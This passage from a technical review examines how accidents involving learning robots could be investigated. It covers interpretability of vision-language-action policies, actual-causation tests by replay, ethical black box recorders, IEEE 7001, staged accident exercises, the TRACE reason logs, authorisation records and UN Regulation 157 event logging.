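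Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most features are specific to a few episodes. They labelled 30 features by hand as "general" or "memorised". A general feature activates briefly at similar events in many episodes, such as whenever the robot grasps something. A memorised feature stays active through one episode or one visual scene. They then trained a simple classifier to sort the rest by how many episodes a feature appears in and how often, how strongly and for how long it activates. It classed 97.4% of features as memorised in a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, 89.2% in a version trained on more varied recordings of real robots, and 99.6% in OpenVLA.

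Swann and colleagues trust the comparison between models more than the absolute percentages, because the classifier also counts some general features as memorised if the events they respond to are rare in the data. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the high percentages to the method, which averaged all the activations at each moment into one vector before training the autoencoder. They say that MIND finds many general features because it keeps the activations separate. But of the 16,384 features in each OpenVLA autoencoder, at most 31 for upcoming actions and 28 for states kept their names when tested from new starting positions. The unnamed features are not necessarily memorised, but an investigator reading a list of active features would still find that most had no tested name.

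A memorised feature, one tied to a single training recording, could be a useful clue. If such a feature was active in the warehouse robot's policy just before the impact, the robot may have been repeating a movement from that recording. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns of this while a robot is running.

Grant and colleagues showed that stored activations can reproduce a whole movement. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was attempting another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the path of the first task. They repeated the experiment on a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where the arm had originally picked it up. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper even if nothing was there.

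### Testing whether the robot acts on a feature

A feature's name describes what is true when the feature is on, but the feature may still have no effect on the robot's movements. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues ran the simulated robot with one feature at a time held at 1.5 times its highest value in training. For 12 of the 14 movement concepts on OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding other features or random directions in the same way made little difference.

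On π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement in one direction made the robot move that way in 6% of steps instead of 36%. The name was still accurate as a prediction, because the feature came on before movements in that direction. Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its actions, since directions inside the network that they had fitted using labels showed the same reversal. An engineer who turned the feature down to prevent the movement could increase it.

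Swann and colleagues ran similar tests. When they strengthened a feature that normally comes on as the gripper lines up with an object, the simulated robot hovered above the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. They also report that changing many features with a clear meaning had little effect or an unpredictable one.

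A successful clamping test shows that a feature can change how the robot moves, but not that the feature's ordinary value affected a particular failed attempt. The clamp pushes the feature beyond any value in the training recordings.

### Detecting and diagnosing failures with MIND

MIND also monitors the named features while the robot works. It tracks which are on, how long they have recently been on and how often they switch, and combines these into a failure score. If the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row, MIND raises an alarm.

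Ahmed and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND reached 0.991 and a similar monitor that used the full activations reached 0.988, a difference within the uncertainty of the two figures. At the alarm thresholds the researchers had set, MIND caught 99% of failures and the other monitor caught 95%, and MIND raised half as many false alarms. Using only named features therefore did not make detection worse.

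Results on the physical arm were much weaker. MIND scored 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for the full activations, and none of the four results was clearly better than chance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect.

When the alarm goes off, MIND calculates each concept's contribution to the score, and a language model summarizes the result in a short note. In one simulated attempt to pick up a bowl, the alarm went off 32 steps after the failure began. Features for closing the gripper had activated repeatedly, but none for holding the bowl had activated. According to the note, the policy had decided to close the gripper too early.

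These notes correctly identified the type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the physical arm, the notes were right for three of the eight stove failures that the researchers could check, and the rule was right for four. The most common mistake was confusing a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had grasped but not put in place. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which does not cover the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another.

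A longer list might correct the type without revealing the cause. The contributions add up exactly to the alarm score, but MIND learned the score's weights from which features tend to accompany failure. Some of those features may come on because the attempt is already failing. In the bowl example, nobody turned off the gripper-closing features and reran the attempt to see whether the robot would pick up the bowl.

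### From general tendencies to one incident

Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, argues that this problem affects the whole field. Interpretability researchers mostly study what a policy encodes and how it tends to behave, but an investigator needs to know which components caused a particular failure. Ko calls this the concept–malfunction gap. Philosophers make the same distinction between general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and claims about an actual cause, such as that one man's smoking caused his cancer.

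Grant and colleagues' experiments show that a real model can represent an instruction that has almost no influence on what the robot does. From the activations of the models that take instructions, they could tell with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction the model had received, for example a normal one or one containing "don't". But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 97% of 30 attempts. Similarly, finding a "person ahead" feature in the warehouse robot's policy would not show whether that feature affected the brakes.

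An event is usually considered an actual cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test.

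Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified it. Let X be one or more variables with the actual value x, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W (possibly empty) such that φ would not have happened if X had taken some other value x′ while W kept the values w that it actually had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
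3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever Billy does.

Which events count as causes can depend on which variables the investigator includes in the model. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone. In a model with only those two variables and the fire, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If the model also includes variables for how the fire started, each is a cause by itself. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of actual cause is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

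The definition only sorts things into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), added a degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1. For the simplified definition, Ko states it as

degree of responsibility = 1/k

where k is the smallest number of variables that one has to change or hold fixed before the outcome depends on the factor in question. It is 0 for anything that is not part of a cause. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, changing one vote changes the result, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins eleven to nil, six votes have to change, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.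 It can be applied to people and firms as well as to parts of a network.

### A robot that does not stop

Ko applies the definition to a robot by treating each component of the network as a variable and testing it by replay. A replay re-runs the incident with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. Because a robot's movements change what its cameras record next, a replay needs a simulator to produce the new images.

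Ko illustrates the method with an invented robot that is 2 metres from a person and heading towards them at 1 metre per second. The incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres. Its acceleration is

a = −2h(1 − s) + g

The hazard signal h is 1 when a person is in view, and it triggers braking. The suppressor s, which ranges from 0 to 1, blocks that braking while the robot has a task to do. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever its speed v falls below 1 metre per second:

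g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

In the incident, h is 1, but s is also 1, so the braking term is zero. The robot never slows down, the drive stays at zero, and after 1.7 seconds the robot is too close. The suppressor is the cause by design, but different methods give different answers.

| Test | What happens | What an investigator might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the hazard signal in the network | The signal is on | The policy registered the person, and the failure remains unexplained |
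| Hide the person in the camera image | The robot does the same thing | The sight of the person made no difference |
| Set s to 0 for one step and look only at the next action | The robot brakes fully | The suppressor is the cause |
| Set s to 0 for one step and replay the whole episode | The incident happens 0.1 seconds later | The suppressor is not the cause |
| Set s to 0 throughout and replay | The robot slows to 0.5 metres per second and the incident happens at 3.3 seconds | The suppressor is not the cause |
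| Set s to 0 throughout, hold g at 0 and replay | The robot stops in time | The suppressor is an actual cause |

The drive accounts for most of the disagreement. With the suppressor off, the brakes slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared, but the drive pushes harder the slower the robot goes. The two balance at half the original speed, which is still enough to reach the person. Turning the suppressor down only partway leaves the robot moving faster than that. The brakes would overcome the drive completely only if s were −1, a value it cannot take.

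The last test holds the drive at zero, its actual value during the incident. The outcome then depends on the suppressor. One variable has changed and one has stayed fixed, so k is 2 and the suppressor's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The drive's degree is 0 because it did nothing during the incident and no change to it would have stopped the robot.

However, the robot would still be dangerous if an engineer repaired only the suppressor. Ko points out that a repair also has to deal with the drive, even though the drive did not cause this incident. Preventing a repeat therefore requires knowing the backups as well as the cause.

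The successful test also relies on a situation that could never arise, because it holds the drive at zero even though the drive comes on whenever the robot slows down. Ko acknowledges that a verdict becomes weaker as the replay moves further from anything the policy would do. A supplier could also truthfully reply that the robot would still have come too close to the person without the suppressor. Calling the suppressor the cause means accepting Halpern's view that what the drive actually did matters more than what it would have done.

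From the example, Ko derives four requirements for testing a cause by replay:

- The investigator must be able to change a component at any step, since faults can build up over time.
- The new value must be one that the policy could produce from some series of observations.
- The investigator must search for the backups in each incident and cannot settle in advance which components to hold fixed.
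- The test must check whether the incident itself still happens, and not only whether the next action changes.

Ko compared existing interpretability methods with these requirements and found none that met all four.

### Obstacles on a real robot

Ko assumes a simulator that faithfully reproduces the incident. For the warehouse accident, the simulator would have to generate the images the robot would have recorded if it had slowed down, and predict what the worker would have done in response. An error in either could reverse the verdict. At a minimum, a replay with nothing changed should reproduce the recorded accident. If the policy starts from random noise, the replay must reuse the original noise, as Grant and colleagues did when they replayed movements on their physical arm.

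Finding the backups is a hard search problem. With n other components, there are 2ⁿ combinations that an investigator could hold fixed, so 50 components already give more than a million billion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. A real policy may have millions of features, and the investigator cannot search only those that were on during the accident, because the drive in Ko's example was off throughout. Ko suggests using faster, approximate methods to draw up a shortlist, but this can leave out the component that matters.

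Real policies seem to have backup features. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model. They interpret this as a sign that several features carry the same concept. But some of the removed features may not have mattered, and removing one at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations. In parts of π0.5 and another model, removing one feature often made the robot fail at the whole task. That does not identify the cause of a particular failure either, just as a car's inability to run without its fuel pump does not show that the pump caused a crash.

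Ko knows the right answer in the example because Ko wrote the equations, but when a fault arises in ordinary training, there is no known answer to check against. Ko describes the work as a position paper and reports no experiment on a real robot model. The paper shows that common methods can give the wrong answer even in a system with three components, but it does not show that the proposed test would find the right answer in a system with millions.

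### What would count as progress

Ko proposes planting faults in a real vision-language-action model. Researchers would train it so that a known component blocks a safety response and another acts as its backup, then test whether a method can find both. The test would be more convincing if the searchers did not know what had been planted, and if some models had no planted fault, to show how often the method wrongly flags a harmless component. The method should also have to beat a simple guess, such as the most strongly active feature, since MIND's notes did no better than a simple rule. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so Ko wants them to be as realistic as possible.

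Investigators can test a diagnosis of a natural fault by checking its predictions. If they conclude that a particular feature blocked the warehouse robot's braking, they should be able to predict in which other aisles and at what speeds the robot would fail to brake. Engineers could try those conditions with a dummy in place of the worker, then repair the feature and its backups and repeat the trials on the physical robot. Correct predictions and a successful repair would be much stronger evidence than a plausible name for the feature. But investigators can reach such a diagnosis by replay only if the robot has stored what it sensed, which version of the policy it was running and the random noise it used.

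## Recording what the robot sensed and did

Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. The early ones stored navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' use of the controls, and modern ones store more than 1,000 quantities. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should have an equivalent. They called it an "ethical black box" because they consider it irresponsible to use robots around people without one.

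The recorder stores the robot's sensor readings, its decisions, the commands it sends to its motors and the positions the motors reach. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's behaviour.

### A draft standard for robot recorders

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of an open standard for such recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it, with contact details. Another lists how many entries the recorder holds and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which can include motor positions, touch and distance readings, camera images, sound, users' commands and the robot's replies. Everything in these records is optional except the time and a few housekeeping fields.

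The robot's version number is optional too, and the draft reserves no field for the version of a learned policy. A manufacturer could store the policy version in one of the fields the draft leaves free, along with the random noise that a replay also needs.

The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel at least 20 metres between images, so the injured worker might not appear in any of them. Manufacturers can record more often, but a full replay would require every image the policy received.

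When the recorder is full, new records overwrite the oldest. According to Winfield and colleagues, an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. The example recorder in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) holds 400 records, which would last about eleven minutes at the suggested rates. If the robot keeps working after an accident, it may therefore erase the evidence. Winfield and colleagues call the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, not when recording should stop or who may read the records.

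The draft also has a field for the robot's decision, with an optional reason. In one example, a robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". Winfield's sample code, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), shows that the programmer has to define these decisions and reasons for each robot. A programmed controller can record the rule that triggered the turn. For a learned policy, a developer would have to add a program that infers a reason from the robot's behaviour, and the log would contain a post-hoc explanation that looks like a recorded fact.

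### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the IEEE has since ratified it. Level 0 means no transparency. In the draft's abbreviated version for robots, the levels for accident investigators are:

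1. The robot has a device that records its surroundings, so that investigators can play back the accident.
2. A data logger stores sensor inputs, users' commands and motor outputs, with dates and times.
3. The logger follows an existing standard and also stores high-level decisions.
4. The logger also stores the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log.

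A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one of the five groups, so a claim of compliance alone means little. Level 4 requires access to the control system's internal processes, but for a neural network that access would not be enough to find the reasons for its decisions. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its behaviour.

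They also consider level 3 sufficient for an invented hospital cleaning robot, partly because it will not learn. This suggests that a learning robot should meet level 4, but such a robot is also the least able to give true reasons for its decisions.

### Three staged accidents

The research project RoboTIPS tested the ethical black box by staging accidents and having people investigate them. In the first scenario, an elderly person falls at home and a care robot fails to call for help. In a pilot in April 2022, five researchers played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. Winfield reports that two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from its log and from sometimes unreliable witnesses. Investigators succeeded again in the full event that July.

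The second case, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become too attached to a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team did not act out the harm to the girl, but investigators identified the cause of the dog's behaviour from testimony and the log.

Winfield and colleagues give a fuller account of the third case, the exoskeleton accident staged in February 2024. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but he returns to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face and he loses consciousness.

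Volunteers played these people, as well as a second supervisor and a paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert. Two other volunteers investigated, knowing only the type of robot involved. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, was already familiar with the method because he had co-written the 2020 proposal for investigating robot accidents.

The recorder stored 12 values once a second. They covered the muscle sensors on Paul's upper arms, the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a fault on the day, it captured no data from the muscle sensors.

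Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denied. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which supported his account. Without the muscle data, however, the investigators could not say with confidence whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. A recorder that takes one reading a second could also miss a quick shove.

The witnesses disagreed about the second accident as well. The manager thought Paul was still upset and had made a wrong movement. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and prevented him from protecting his face. In the log, every value fell to zero when the accident happened, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected the power as part of the scenario. The interviews established that Paul had ignored his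 manager's advice and was working unsupervised, which the log could not show.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. But they also say that a log full of zeros could mean the recorder had failed, and they recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The zeros are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear, but Paul's account of a frame that stopped responding helps to rule out a recorder fault.

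The investigators recommended keeping coworkers at a safe distance, requiring work to stop when a manager says so, preventing the exoskeleton from freezing under load if the power fails, and adding an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They could recommend the measure against freezing without knowing why the power had failed.

They found the log hard to interpret and wanted a tool for visualising it, as level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires. They also wished they had read it before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. However, they warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive and incomplete. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) treats a recorder's data as another form of witness testimony, to be considered alongside what people say.

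Language models can make logs easier to read. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra et al., 2024) describes a recorder for mobile robots. Software removes irrelevant messages from the log, and a language model uses the remaining entries to explain events such as a cancelled goal or a change of route. If the log does not contain the reason for an action, any reason the model gives is a guess.

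None of the staged accidents depended on a decision by a learned policy. The care robot followed preset behaviour, the robot dog had a computer virus and the exoskeleton lost power. The exercises show that investigators can use logs and witness accounts to correct each other, but they did not test whether a recorder helps when a robot with power and no broken parts fails to brake.

### TRACE and the recording of reasons

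Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a system that records reasons as the robot makes its decisions. TRACE divides decision-making into four layers:

1. Semantic perception identifies objects and people. For each one, it records the type, position and confidence, and which sensor readings support the identification.
2. Belief reasoning builds a graph of what the robot infers from these objects, such as "aisle blocked", with links back to the evidence.
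3. Action synthesis compares possible actions and chooses one. It records the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen differently.
4. Execution verification compares the intended movement with the actual one and stores a timestamped record of the whole cycle.

In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log recorded the distance and a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. According to the log, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2.

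Temel measures the quality of the log in three ways. Evidence traceability is the share of the factors in a decision d that the log links to a sensor reading:

ET(d) = (factors with a recorded link to a sensor reading) / (all factors in d)

Temporal continuity is the share of a period, from t₁ to t₂, that has no gaps in the record:

TC = 1 − (sum of all gaps) / (t₂ − t₁)

Decision reconstructability is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and 0 if any of them is missing:

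DR(d) = 1[action in log] × 1[alternatives in log] × 1[reason in log]

Each bracketed term is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is not.

Temel tested TRACE on a simulated robot in a 50 by 30 metre warehouse. Each of the five scenarios, which included a clear path, a nearby pedestrian and an approaching forklift, ran for 100 decision cycles. At ten cycles a second, the 500 cycles amount to 50 seconds of operation. Temel reports 98.6% traceability, 99.0% continuity and 98.1% reconstructability.

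The last figure, 98.1%, conflicts with Temel's own count of 23 records out of 500 that could not be fully reconstructed, which gives 95.4%. The 98.1% is the average of the five scenario scores, but 100 cycles that each count as 0 or 1 cannot produce some of those scores, such as 96.6%. The lower figure is more plausible because Temel programmed the simulation to cut off the reason in 2% of cycles and to run out of time for the counterfactuals in 2.5%, which would produce about 22 failures in 500. The result therefore mostly reflects failure rates that Temel chose.

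Temel concludes that TRACE substantially outperforms post-hoc methods, but did not run any of them. The traceability scores of 25–30% for LIME and 30–35% for SHAP are estimates based on what each method is designed to do.

A more basic problem is that the measures assess whether the log contains a reason, not whether the reason is true. A robot that logged "obstacle detected" and an invented alternative for every action would score 100% for reconstructability. Temel acknowledges that the measures do not show whether investigators would find the records useful, but that caveat does not cover whether the recorded reasons are true.

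In the simulation, the recorded reasons may well be true, because TRACE chooses the action from the distances and risks it records. It resembles a behaviour tree in this respect. Temel says TRACE can also be wrapped around existing software that exposes the objects it has detected, its beliefs and the actions it is considering. A vision-language-action model may have no explicit list of these. A developer could let TRACE choose the action, but then the learned policy would no longer control the robot. If the policy kept control and TRACE recorded a reason for each movement, that reason would be post hoc.

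If TRACE uses a neural network only to recognise objects, its record of the later steps could be accurate. But if the network failed to detect a worker, TRACE would record a clear path as the reason for driving on. That record would correctly explain the planner's choice, but not why the network failed to detect her.

### Storage, access and privacy

Temel estimates that TRACE would produce 2–5 kilobytes per cycle, or 1.7–4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. For 100,000 robots and six months of records, he puts the total at more than 30 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That total uses the low end of his daily estimate, and the high end would give about 76 petabytes. He expects compression to reduce the 30 petabytes to 2–5 petabytes, but has not tested this at scale.

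To save more space, he would keep full records for 24 hours, then keep them only for decisions the system had flagged and summarize the rest. This could cause problems if an injury comes to light late, or if investigators want to know whether other robots behaved the same way without hurting anyone.

These figures exclude the camera images that a replay would need. An image in the draft standard's example takes up about 307 kilobytes. At ten images a second, one camera running continuously would produce about 265 gigabytes a day, more than sixty times Temel's highest estimate. As a practical compromise, the recorder could overwrite full images after a short time unless a collision or an emergency stop triggers it to save them. The random noise needs very little space, since the robot can store just the seed, the number from which its software generates the noise.

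Investigators also need access to the records. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of automated-car crashes have had to rely on manufacturers for data from proprietary recorders. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says lawyers are likely to need both the recorder's data and an account of how the robot makes decisions, and warns that manufacturers may treat that account as a trade secret. Temel cites as an advantage of TRACE that outsiders could audit its records without access to the network's weights. Without the weights, however, they could not rerun the network to check whether a recorded reason was true.

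The purpose of an investigation can also limit who may use its records. Winfield and colleagues explain that in aviation, information from major accident investigations can be reserved for improving safety, so courts and employers cannot use it to punish people or settle claims. This encourages witnesses to speak openly. If the same rule applied to the warehouse robot's recorder, the log could help prevent another accident, but the injured worker might not be able to use it to seek compensation.

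Recorders also collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected the care robot's log to include video, voice recordings and data from home sensors about the resident's position and condition. They left open the research question of how much of people's interaction with a robot investigators need. The hospital cleaning robot in the IEEE 7001 example records no personal data, but a warehouse robot that steers by camera would have to record images of workers to allow a full replay, because those images are part of the policy's input. Overwriting the images quickly would protect the workers better than keeping the images for six months.

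### The step between input and output

A recorder that samples often enough can capture most of what happened in the warehouse, including the robot's speed, its camera footage and whether it sent a command to brake. Why the policy didn't send that command cannot be determined from the log, because different processes inside the network can produce the same log.

In Ko's example, a suppressor blocked the hazard signal. The images and movements would have been the same if the network had never registered the person. An engineer would need to repair the suppressor in the first case and the robot's perception in the second, but could not tell from a log of inputs and outputs which repair was needed.

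Recording the network's activations as well may add no information, because investigators who have the exact inputs, weights and noise can recompute them. The recorder is useful for investigating why the policy acted as it did mainly because it makes such reruns possible.

The log would also be incomplete about the people involved. The draft standard requires the name of one person responsible for the robot and has an optional field for the text of a command, but no field for who gave it. Investigators might therefore learn that the robot was travelling fast and that someone had turned off slow mode, but not that the site manager and the remote assistant had each done so.

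## Recording who authorised or enabled an action

An authorisation record shows who approved, permitted, instructed or supervised a robot's action, when, and within what limits. It can be complete even if nobody can explain the robot's neural network, because it describes the conduct of people and firms.

### What the record contains

Researchers have worked out such records in most detail for software agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe each action by the chain of people and programs whose authority lies behind it, the operation, its target and details, the permitted scope, the time limits, and the evidence available for an audit. For a learning robot, a useful record needs six items:

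1. Who acted. The entry should name a person, since a shared login such as "site-admin" could belong to anyone on the shift.
2. Their role. A technician who installs an update on instructions answers for the installation, but someone else answers for the choice of update.
3. What they permitted. An investigator can check "high speed in aisle 4" against what the robot did. "Get the orders out by noon" states a goal and leaves the permission to guesswork.
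4. The limits and expiry. These cover the places, robots and tasks to which the permission applies, and when it ends.
5. What they knew. The record can store the test results, warnings and camera images that the person had on screen at the time.
6. The software version. A permission based on one version's safety record may be unsuitable for the next.

Surapani and colleagues propose that nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they received. For example, if the supplier allows high speed only where no people work, a site manager cannot validly allow it in an aisle that people share with the robot. An investigator can check this only if the record contains both the supplier's limits and the manager's permission. Surapani and colleagues also want permissions to end with the task, because a permission that runs until midnight stays valid after the trip it was for has ended.

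The hardest item to record is what a person knew. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the permission. It does not prove that the signer understood or intended what followed, and Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography cannot prove this either. The record looks the same whether someone approved carefully or without reading the test results.

### From design approval to live supervision

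A robot's speed on a single trip can depend on decisions that people in several firms made over months or years. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) developed an approach for such systems. The provenance of data is its history, including where it came from and who processed it. Decision provenance extends this to decisions by recording the chain of inputs that led to a decision and the effects that followed, both when people design a system and when it runs. The records identify the organisations that supplied and received data, and can include system settings and the actions of staff.

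If a faulty sensor from one firm causes another firm's machine to misbehave, an investigator without such records may never learn that the first firm was involved. Singh and colleagues add that the records can also clear a firm by showing that it made the right decisions.

PROV is a standard vocabulary for recording these histories. It links things, activities and the parties responsible for them through relations such as "used" and "acted on behalf of". In the warehouse, the robot's trip used a speed permission, the remote assistant issued that permission, and the assistant acted on behalf of an employer. Following the "acted on behalf of" links back to the start gives the full chain of authority.

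Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply a similar idea to whole organisations. They call a process reviewable if its records let an outsider examine it from commissioning the system to investigating its effects. They draw on English administrative law, under which judges review how a public body reached a decision as well as the decision itself. They argue that the problem often lies outside the machine-learning model, for instance when the model is used for a purpose it does not suit, and that no explanation of the model would reveal this.

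Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, extend reviewability from decisions about people, such as welfare and credit decisions, to connected devices that act on the physical world. They want records of who was involved and in what role, and say these records need not expose a model's inner workings.

For a learning robot, the chain begins with design approval, when someone at the supplier decides what the learned policy will control. The policy might be the only thing that can apply the brakes, or a separate scanner might also be able to stop the robot. At release, someone judges a particular version fit for use based on particular tests. At site deployment, someone decides where the robot works and who shares the space with it. After that, people grant permissions that change what the robot may do from day to day, and supervisors watch it, answer its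 requests and can stop it.

The robot's log can capture only the later decisions that authorised or enabled an action. Earlier ones are recorded in test reports, contracts and minutes of meetings, if anyone kept them. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible fail to record something because they do not realise it matters. They also warn against recording everything, since too much irrelevant detail can hide what a reviewer needs.

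A partial record can mislead. If the warehouse recorded the site's permissions but the supplier did not record its release decisions, the accident would look like the site's doing.

### Authorising and enabling

A person authorises an action by deliberately permitting it, and enables an action by making it possible. The site manager who lifted slow mode both authorised and enabled the robot's high speed. A technician who disconnects a safety scanner and forgets to reconnect it enables the robot to enter an aisle it should avoid, but does not authorise it to do so. A manager who permits high speed after a software error has removed the speed limit authorises it without enabling it, because the robot could already go that fast.

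Someone who authorises an action usually does not approve everything it makes possible. If a manager permits a robot to run at high speed and it hits a worker, nobody has authorised the collision, even though a faster robot needs more room to stop. The firm therefore cannot answer every question about the accident by saying that the manager authorised the speed.

A person can also enable an action by failing to intervene, but only if they could have intervened. The record therefore has to show that the supervisor was on duty, received an alert or image in time, and had a working stop control. A log of commands is not enough, because a supervisor who does nothing sends no command.

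The official summary of the 2019 accident with the driverless pallet vehicle records an enabling act, the change to the vehicle's software, but not whether anyone had authorised it.

### What a car must store under UN Regulation No. 157

Cars already carry a device that distinguishes what the machine did from what a person did. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

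The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, ready to take over. Under the regulation from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, the system may switch on only after a deliberate action by the driver, and only if its data storage is working.

The storage system must make an entry when any of these things happens:

- The system switches on.
- The system switches off, because the driver used its switch or overrode it with the steering wheel, accelerator or brake.
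- The car asks the driver to take over. Possible reasons include a planned or unplanned event, an absent, unbelted or unresponsive driver, a system failure, and the driver's use of the pedals or indicator.
- The system reduces or blocks the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The car detects a collision, or something triggers its separate event data recorder.
- The car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring it to a safe stop if the driver does not take over.
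- The system or the vehicle has a severe failure.
- The car starts, finishes or abandons a lane change, or deliberately crosses a lane marking. Most of these entries are compulsory only when they come shortly before a more serious event, such as a collision.

Each entry contains the event, the reason if the regulation lists one, the date, and the time to within a second. Entries with the same time must show their order. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was on the car. The draft standard for robot recorders makes the version optional.

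These entries usually show whether the driver or the automated system was driving. If the system switched on at 14:02 and had not switched off when the car detected a collision at 14:31, the system was driving. The entries for blocked input cover a less obvious case, in which the driver turned the wheel but the system overrode the turn because it had detected that it would cause a crash. However, the log has no required field for the driver's name, so it can show that a person was driving without identifying them.

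The system's log also shows some failures to intervene. If the system judges that the driver is unavailable, it must warn the driver at once, and it must ask the driver to take over if the warning lasts 15 seconds. An entry for that request, followed by a minimum-risk manoeuvre and no override, shows that the driver did not respond. The log cannot show whether the driver was asleep, ill or unaware of the warning.

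The log records much less about why the car acted. The regulation lists reasons for switching the system off and for asking the driver to take over, but none for starting an emergency manoeuvre. If the car brakes hard for a shadow, the log will contain the start and end of the manoeuvre and the software version. If it fails to brake for a stationary lorry, the log may have no entry until the collision.

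The UN group that worked on these systems wanted data that could "establish the cause of any crash" and identify the status of the system and the driver, according to *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, a presentation by one of its chairs (Doherty, 2021). The list of events serves the second aim far better than the first. A working-party report on GlobalAutoRegs records that regulators later agreed the data could help to decide liability, but that this was not its main purpose.

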